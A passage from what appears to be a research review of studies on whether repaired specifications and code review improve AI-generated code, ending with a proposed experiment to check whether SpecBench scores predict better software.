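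Chance could also account for part of the gain over Gemini alone. With the trained model's plans, Gemini solved 31 tasks it had failed before, but failed 17 it had solved.

Ma and colleagues measured how much repairing a specification can help. They had programs written for 20 research methods, first from a description that lacked one detail and then with that detail added. The share that passed all tests rose from 45 to 85 percent, and the share that implemented the detail as intended rose from 30 to 90 percent. So before the repair, at least three of the nine programs that passed did not implement the intended method. These effects are large for a single detail, but Ma and colleagues supplied the correct answers. An agent that had to find the gap first would gain much less, because the models rarely found one.

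*TestSuiteBench* (2026) reports that programs passed more of the reference tests after its draft specifications were corrected. But the corrections depended on writing code, because agents wrote programs and tests from each draft and another agent fixed the text wherever it had caused a failure. Some of the added detail also came from the reference tests, which would by itself raise scores on those tests.

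Evidence from ordinary projects is weaker. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found slightly fewer bugs per thousand lines in repositories with better specifications (rank correlation −0.18). Careful teams probably write both better specifications and better code, so the specifications may not be the cause.

Miller found a clear benefit from review, but the reviewer was checking finished code. When the larger model checked the smaller one's functions for bugs, the share of solved problems rose from 78.0 to 87.8 percent. On a second set of problems, most of which had only a one-line description, it rose by just 2.3 points. The smaller gain fits the idea that a reviewer needs a good specification to check the code against, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

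None of these studies tests whether a higher score on a benchmark like SpecBench leads to better software. To test this, several agents would review the same proposals, and a single person or model would revise each proposal separately for each review. The same coding agent would then build every version, and the tests would have to cover the questions that the original text left open. If the versions based on the highest-scoring agents' reviews didn't produce better programs, the agents' benchmark scores would be weak evidence of the design judgement that matters for code.
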